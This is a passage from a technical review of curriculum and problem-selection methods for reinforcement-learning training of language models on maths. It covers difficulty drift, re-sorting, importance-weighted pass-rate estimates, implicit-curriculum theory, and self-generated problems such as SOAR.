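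Li and colleagues also report that 53% of the problems became easier and then harder, or the reverse, counting only changes of at least 12.5 percentage points. But 12.5 points is the standard error of the difference between two such measurements when the true pass rate is 50%, so chance would produce many reversals of that size over 14 checkpoints. When they counted only changes of at least 25 points, the share fell to 5%. The rise in the average pass rate is much stronger evidence that difficulty changes than the reversals are.

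They also checked a fixed easy-to-hard schedule while it was running. At six points they tested the current model on the next 500 problems in the schedule:

| Training step | Average pass rate before training | Average pass rate now |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 2,500 | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| 3,500 | 75.3% | 83.8% |
| 4,500 | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| 5,500 | 39.9% | 55.7% |
| 6,500 | 13.6% | 15.4% |

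Each block of problems was easier than planned, but every later block was still harder than the one before. This may be why the schedule remained competitive in accuracy despite its outdated scores. A method can use old scores for a long time if it needs only a broad order of difficulty, but not if it needs problems with pass rates near 50%.

### Drift within a bandit's bins

A bandit can partly compensate by changing which bins it draws from, as TSC did. Over 500 steps, the pass rate in the four-of-eight bin rose only from 51% to 58%, and the reward spread in the two bins TSC used most stayed near 0.40.

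The bins did deteriorate slightly in longer runs. The share of TSC's groups with zero variance rose from 10.7% in the first 250 steps of a 1,000-step run to 14.2% in the last 250. Koyluoglu suggests that the bins had become more mixed, because a problem stays in its original bin even after the model has learned to solve it. TSC also returns to the same problems more often than uniform sampling does, which could also raise the share of zero-variance groups.

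Scoring the problems again would use more rollouts than it saved at this scale. The three middle bins hold 18% of the pool, so eight new attempts at each of their problems would take about 55,000 rollouts. The whole 1,000-step run generates 64,000, and the increase in zero-variance groups wastes at most about 2,200 of them. Koyluoglu expects updated bins to matter more in much longer runs, but did not compare them with fixed ones.

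### Sorting again during training

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, call the change in a problem's difficulty during training "difficulty shift". Their method, Adaptive Difficulty Curriculum Learning (ADCL), keeps an easy-to-hard schedule but corrects it along the way:

1. The untrained model tries every problem, and the developer sorts the pool by pass rate and cuts it into consecutive batches.
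2. The model trains on the easiest batch.
3. The updated model tries the problems in the next batch, and ADCL sorts that batch again by the new pass rates.
4. The model trains on the re-sorted batch, and the cycle repeats until no batches are left.

Scoring only the next batch takes less computation than self-paced learning, which scores the whole pool each time. But a problem can then never move to another batch, however much its difficulty has changed.

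Zhang and colleagues took 6,894 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved between 10% and 90% of the time and divided them into four batches. To measure how much each new sorting differed from the old one, they calculated the share of problem pairs whose order had flipped. It was 33.1% for the second batch, 36.3% for the third and 36.9% for the fourth. A random order would flip 50%, so each of these batches kept little of its original order.

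This seems to conflict with the stable ranking on GSM8K, where a comparable calculation gives about 17% flipped pairs by the end of training. The main difference is probably the range of difficulty. Li and colleagues ranked problems from the whole training set, many of them far apart, while each ADCL batch contains problems that started with similar pass rates, so a small change or a little measurement noise can swap two of them. Scoring a batch twice with the same model would have shown how many flips come from noise, but the ADCL paper does not report doing this. The increase from batch to batch fits a growing shift, but it is small.

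ADCL narrowly beat the fixed schedule on all five maths tests, solving ten more of the 872 problems in total. The largest margin was on AIME 2025, where the model solved nine of the 30 problems within eight attempts, compared with seven with the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule had already beaten plain GRPO on every test, so most of the improvement over GRPO came without re-sorting.

Re-sorting also takes a lot of compute. If it uses 32 attempts per problem, as the initial scoring did, re-sorting three of the four batches takes about 165,000 rollouts. One pass of GRPO through the full pool, with eight rollouts per problem, takes about 55,000.

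### Updating difficulty without new rollouts

Old rollouts can also yield new difficulty estimates. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) first measured the error in existing estimates during GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. They compared the failure rate in a fresh group of rollouts with estimates from five methods, including the problem's most recent failure rate, a Bayesian record of past results and the model's own judgement of difficulty.

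The pass rates of two fresh groups of rollouts for the same problem already differed by about 0.17 on average. All five methods' predictions were off by more than 0.25, or about two rollouts in eight, and their errors began to grow after roughly 40 steps. Even methods that update during training can therefore give outdated estimates as the policy changes.

DARE stores each problem's past rollouts and weights them by how likely the current policy would be to write them:

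estimated pass rate = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = current probability of rollout k / its probability when generated

Here rₖ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two of eight stored rollouts are correct. If training has made each correct one twice as likely and each wrong one two-thirds as likely, each group's weights add up to 4, and the estimate rises from 25% to 50%. The policy has to process the stored rollouts again but does not generate new ones. The weights can become extreme for long rollouts, so DARE limits their size. For a problem with no stored rollouts, DARE starts from the results on problems with similar text.

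This estimate was more accurate than the other five, but the benefit was mostly faster training. When Zhou and colleagues used each method only to select problems with an estimated pass rate of 50%, the model reached 69.8% on MATH500 both with their estimate and with its own much less accurate judgement of difficulty, compared with 67.4% with random selection. Out-of-date difficulty estimates are a problem, but correcting them has not yet clearly improved final accuracy.

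### Does the pool contain anything to learn from?

The remaining assumption is the only one that every method here shares. It holds for pools like DeepScaleR but fails almost completely in the setting chosen by Sundaram and colleagues, who kept only problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts.

Sorting such a pool by pass rate puts every problem in the same bin. Labels such as the MATH levels could still divide it, but SEC's payoff would be close to zero for every level, so it would keep sampling them almost equally. DAPO does not rely on bins, but it would discard nearly every group it generated and have difficulty filling a batch. Sundaram and colleagues' broader point, that the most learnable problems may be missing from the available data, therefore applies equally to DAPO and SEC.

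## What can selection do about problems the model never solves?

Selection can't directly teach a model to solve a problem it always fails, because with right-or-wrong rewards the expected update, p(1 − p) · (c − w), is zero when the success rate p is zero. It can help only if practice on other problems raises p. Koyluoglu found little sign of this, as better selection mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

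The pass rate is rarely exactly zero, because a language model gives some probability to almost any answer. But if a model solves a problem once in a million tries, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight rollouts will contain a success.

### How practice on one problem can raise another's pass rate

Suppose the model takes a small training step of size η on an easier problem, one that it sometimes solves. If g is the update from that problem, the pass rate of the hard problem changes by about

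change in p = η · p(1 − p) · [(c − w) · g]

Here p, c and w all refer to the hard problem. Its pass rate rises if g makes its correct solutions more likely relative to its wrong ones. This can happen when both problems need the same algebraic trick.

The gain is proportional to the pass rate p, so at first it is too small to see. Suppose each step raises p by 1% of its current value. A pass rate of one in a million then takes about 700 steps to reach one in a thousand, and another 230 to reach one in a hundred. A developer who tests the problem with eight rollouts would see only failures for most of that time. If a filter deleted the problem at the start, it would no longer be available for training when it became useful.

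This example assumes that the easier problem keeps helping at the same rate, but Kordi and colleagues found that training on one level of difficulty helps less with levels further from it. Training on the easiest problems may therefore never enable the model to solve the hardest. Training on a series of intermediate problems could, if practice at each level helps with the next.

### How a range of difficulty can act as a curriculum

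Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed such a series mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In their task, the model receives a starting state and a list of operations, and must give the final state. This is like working out the final order of a deck of cards from its starting order and a list of named shuffles. The number of operations, L, sets the difficulty.

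The model is a transformer with a single layer. It already knows how to carry out each operation, but it has to learn which operation in the prompt comes next. The reward depends only on the final state. If Δ is roughly the probability of getting one step right, then

pass rate ≈ Δ^L

learning signal ∝ Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The learning signal combines the chance of success on the whole problem with the room for improvement on each step. For three lengths, it works out as follows:

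| Chance of a correct step | 5 operations | 15 operations | 45 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.000015 | under 10⁻¹³ |
| 90% | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 99% | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, only the five-operation problems teach the model anything. They improve a skill that the longer problems also need, so the 15-operation problems start to contribute, and later the 45-operation ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the order emerges without a schedule. (The table understates the differences, since finding the right operation is harder in a longer list.)

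A large gap in difficulty can interrupt the process. Suppose the pool contains only problems with five operations and problems with 500. At a step accuracy of 99%, the model solves 95% of the short problems, so it can learn little more from them. It solves fewer than 1% of the long ones, and their learning signal is only 0.00007.

Two theorems make this precise for a mixture in which each length is R times the one before. They concern the wait between mastering one length, with a pass rate of 99%, and reaching a pass rate of 1% on the next. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the results are

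large gaps: wait = (L_max / η) · d^(C − 1)

small gaps: wait ≤ (L_max / η) · d^(C − 1 − C²/(C + R))

d is the number of possible states, L_max is the longest length and η is the step size. The constant C measures how sharply the pretrained part of the model separates the right next state from wrong ones. "Small gaps" means that R is at least 2 and stays below a fixed limit as d grows, while "large gaps" means that R grows with d. Small gaps therefore shorten the wait by a power of d. Another result shows that if the model trains only on problems longer than 2C, the initial signal is exponentially small in their length.

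The proofs assume a very large number of states and operations whose order matters. They also assume that a wrong sequence almost never leads to the right final state, so a reward is good evidence of correct steps. The analysis uses exact average updates, without the sampling noise of a real run.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea with GRPO on multiplication, where the number of digits sets the difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on products of three-digit or four-digit numbers, and also improved on nearby lengths. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

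In the next experiments, each batch mixed several lengths. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. The models learned closely spaced lengths one after another and reached some accuracy on the longest, but with widely spaced lengths, progress stalled and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

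The comparison with the smaller model is more convincing because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. The widely spaced mixture even gave that model more practice at nine digits, with a third of the problems at that length instead of a seventh. The larger model may have failed at 18-digit multiplication simply because it is much harder than 10-digit multiplication.

The implicit curriculum is consistent with Mordig and colleagues' finding that random order worked as well as easy-to-hard order. It is also a reason to be cautious about permanently deleting easy problems. In the analysis, training on short problems keeps improving the shared skill slightly after the model has mastered them, and a long plateau ends only because of these small gains.

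The weak transfer that Kordi and colleagues found is compatible with this account, because the account requires transfer only between neighbouring levels. However, Huang and colleagues point out that a harder problem may need a rare skill that the easier problems never use, not just more of the same skill. Their analysis does not cover that case.

### What the curriculum theorems guarantee

A pair of papers from a group at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois asks how much a model can gain by choosing its own training problems. In the first, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, consider selection from an existing pool. Training starts from a reference model that writes the correct reasoning for each problem with a probability of at least 1/C, where C is the "coverage" constant. The main theorem assumes that

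- some model in the available class solves every problem,
- the models in that class are deterministic,
- each problem has a single correct answer, and
- the checker makes no mistakes.

Let d measure the complexity of the class of models, and let ε be the error rate that the developer will accept. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of rollouts is

without selection: d · C / ε

with selection: d · C + d / ε

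If d is 100, C is 1,000 and ε is 1%, the formulas give 10 million rollouts without selection and 110,000 with it. The reduction comes from boosting, a classical technique that combines many mediocre models into an accurate one. Each new model trains on a small set of problems, drawn mainly from those the earlier models got wrong, and needs only 75% accuracy on problems drawn this way. The final answer is the one most of the models give. The search for correct solutions, which takes many rollouts, is needed only for these small sets. For the rest of the pool, checking the current models' answers is enough.

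A similar theorem covers supervised fine-tuning. Selection reduces the number of written solutions needed from about d/ε to about d, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

None of this helps with a problem that the reference model can't solve. As the chance of a correct solution falls towards zero, C grows without limit and the guarantee becomes useless. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their filter "simply gives up on these prompts".

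The second paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), goes further by letting the learner cut long problems into shorter ones. Its task resembles the card puzzle. An unknown rule updates a state T times, and the learner must predict the final state. Since the same rule applies at every step, any series of consecutive steps from a long problem is a valid shorter problem.

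Suppose the reference model completes a block of B steps half the time, and a full problem has 20 blocks. Its chance of solving the whole problem in one try is then about one in a million. But it can retry the first block until the checker confirms the block's end state, start the second block from there, and so on. Solving the problem this way takes about 40 block attempts on average.

The confirmed states divide the long problem into 20 short blocks. The learner trains on a selection of these blocks, again with boosting, and then chains its short-range predictions. Errors accumulate along the chain, so the error rate per block must be at most 1.25% to guarantee an error rate of at most 25% over all 20.

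The main theorem for this setting says that the number of calls to the checker is at most about

d/ε + (T/B) · d · C_answer + d · C_steps

C_answer is one divided by the reference model's minimum chance of reaching the right state at the end of a block. C_steps is one divided by its minimum chance of getting every step in the block right. Both depend only on the block length, whereas the first paper's C applies to the whole problem and can grow exponentially with the number of blocks. The paper calls this "coverage expansion".

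The same approach also needs less supervision. Labeling every intermediate state requires a number of labels at least proportional to T, but with the self-made curriculum the number grows more slowly than any power of T.

This method guarantees progress on problems the model almost never solves at first, but it depends on a checker that can judge intermediate states. The answer key to a competition problem covers only the final answer, and most such problems don't divide into independent pieces that follow the same rule. The method also goes beyond selection because it creates new problems from those in the pool.

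### Hints and other signals

If a developer has a correct solution to a hard problem, they can make the problem easier by giving the model the first part of the solution (a prefix) and letting it continue from there. Huang and colleagues cite two methods that do this, POPE and PrefixRL.

Giving the model the first steps of a solution as a hint makes it more likely to succeed. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, its chance of success from the start is about one in a thousand. With the first seven steps given, it is one in eight, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success rises from under 1% to 66%. The developer can shorten the hint as the model improves. Hints work on single problems and don't require an easier problem with the same content, but someone must supply at least part of a solution. The model must also learn to produce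 the opening steps itself, which it doesn't practise while they are given.

Another approach leaves the problem unchanged and gives zero-variance groups a learning signal. It can raise the probability of tokens in all-correct groups and lower it in all-wrong ones, with each token's weight based on entropy, the policy's uncertainty about the next token.

When every answer in a group is wrong, penalizing those answers makes them less likely but doesn't identify a correct one. Suppose a penalty lowers the probability of one wrong answer from 20% to 10%, and the freed probability spreads over all other answers in proportion to their current probabilities. Every other answer, right or wrong, becomes 12.5% more likely, so a correct answer with a chance of one in a million rises to 1.125 in a million. Penalizing wrong answers is more promising when there are only a few possible answers, or when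 the model already solves the problem occasionally.

### SOAR: a model that writes its own easier problems

Sundaram and colleagues tested whether a model that solves none of the problems in a pool can write problems that help it progress. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had failed all 128 tries at each of 719 problems from the MATH test set and 1,428 from HARP, a collection of competition problems. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

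Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 problems, with answers. It never sees the hard problems, and nothing checks whether its answers are correct.
2. The student trains on each set for ten steps, in four separate runs per set.
3. The teacher's reward for a set is the average rise in the student's accuracy on 64 of the hard training problems.
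4. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, an improved student becomes the new starting point, and the set that produced it joins a permanent collection.

The reward is therefore measured progress, as in the work of Graves and Matiisen, instead of a proxy such as reward spread. After up to 200 rounds, the collection contains 128 to 256 problems. New students then train on both the collection and the hard problems. The table compares them with students that received other extra problems or none. Pass@1 is the average success rate in a single try, and pass@32 is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries:

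| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@1 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems only, four times the rollouts | 1.4% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Plus problems from a teacher with a proxy reward | 1.0% | 14.1% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| Plus SOAR problems | 1.7% | 18.9% | 0.7% | 12.3% |
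| Plus 128 real HARP problems | 2.4% | 23.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Plus 128 real MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Plus the full MATH training set | 2.7% | 22.0% | 1.7% | 16.2% |

The paper reports that SOAR raised pass@1 fourfold on MATH and twofold on HARP, compared with training on the hard problems alone. But the averages in its tables show increases of 3.4 times and 1.75 times, or 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The student still failed more than 98% of the time on a single try. Training on the hard problems alone with four times the rollouts nearly matched SOAR's pass@1 on MATH.

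The gains in pass@32 are more impressive. On MATH, pass@32 almost doubled, with about 33 more of the 360 test problems solved, and extra rollouts alone achieved much less. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for SOAR's pass@32 on MATH.

The MATH runs also provide direct evidence of transfer. Students trained only on SOAR problems for the first 64 steps, then only on the hard problems, and kept improving after the switch. The SOAR problems also raised pass@32 on hard questions from OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not used, from 6.9% to between 10.6% and 12.0%.

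The pass rates in this test were very low but not all zero. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a better than even chance of failing it 128 times in a row, and the untrained model solved 7.5% of the MATH test problems within 32 new tries. Training also used 32 rollouts per problem, so roughly one group in 13 would have contained a success from the start. The reward also gave a little credit for putting an answer in the required box. Direct training therefore had a weak signal to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show that SOAR can help when there is no signal.

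On MATH, easier real problems worked better than SOAR's problems, and 128 of the real ones did about as well as the full training set of 6,750. A developer who can find suitable easier problems should therefore add those first. The choice of real problems still matters, because on HARP, SOAR's problems worked better than 128 real HARP problems and about as well as 128 from MATH.

The teacher's problems were often flawed. Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and it rated about 63% of the problems as well posed and only about a third as having a correct answer. One problem was to find x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y², which has no single solution, and the teacher gave the answer as 3. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that is stuck, a question's structure and content matter more than a correct answer.

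### What happens with a proxy reward

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a reward that takes less compute and doesn't measure progress. The reward for a question was zero if the student failed it in all 32 tries, and otherwise 1 minus the student's success rate. On average, this reward is highest for questions with a pass rate of about 11%, so it favours harder questions than reward spread does.

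With this reward, the teachers' questions became much more alike. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct concepts in a set, was 10.8 for 128 of their questions. It was 34.9 for the untrained teacher and between 32.0 and 34.7 for teachers rewarded for measured progress. The proxy teachers gave correct answers more often, about 55% of the time, but their students learned less. One of the three proxy teachers produced questions that led to little or no progress on any dataset.

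Using measured progress takes far more computation. Each round of SOAR needs at least 16 student runs, and each run generates about 2,560 rollouts, so 200 rounds take at least 8 million rollouts. One SOAR run used 32 H100 or H200 processors for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 processor-hours. Training a new student on the finished collection took about 96 processor-hours. Sundaram and colleagues tested the method only on maths with one 3-billion-parameter model, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

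### Generating problems with adjustable difficulty

For some tasks, a program can write new problems with guaranteed answers. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use such programs during training and search for settings that suit the current policy. They call each combination of settings a level. In Countdown, one level might use four numbers up to 10 and targets up to 100, while another uses six numbers up to 100 and targets up to 1,000. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which levels are harder.

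The method scores each problem by its "regret", which has the same formula as SOAR's proxy reward. With eight rollouts, one correct answer gives a regret of 0.875, four give 0.5, and none or eight give 0. Average regret is then highest for problems the model solves about 26% of the time. With more rollouts per problem, it peaks at a lower pass rate.

The method averages the regret over recent problems from each level and keeps a limited set of levels to draw from. It draws more often from levels with high regret and those it hasn't used for a while. It also draws some completely random levels and some slightly altered versions of existing levels, most often existing levels where the policy succeeds between 5% and 95% of the time. A small change to a solvable level can produce a slightly harder one that the policy may be able to learn next.

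Faro and colleagues also change GRPO's advantage formula, dividing by the average absolute deviation of the rewards instead of the standard deviation. Every group with both successes and failures then has the same total absolute advantage, so a group with one success in eight counts as much as a group with four.

The experiments compared the method with fixed pools, random levels and adaptive sampling on five puzzle, maths and graph tasks, using three model families. Models trained with the method improved more than those trained on fixed pools, and the gap was largest in long runs, where the other methods levelled off. On the Dice task, models trained with the method scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline. Altering high-regret levels accounted for much of the continued progress in long runs.

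The regret formula may work better here than in SOAR because it only chooses the generator's settings. The generator still guarantees valid problems and correct answers, and its random draws keep adding variety. The method also needs no separate student runs, since it calculates regret from rollouts that training already generates. But it works only for tasks with a suitable generator. For example, it can produce gradually harder Countdown puzzles, but it can't write easier problems that prepare the model for an arbitrary competition problem.
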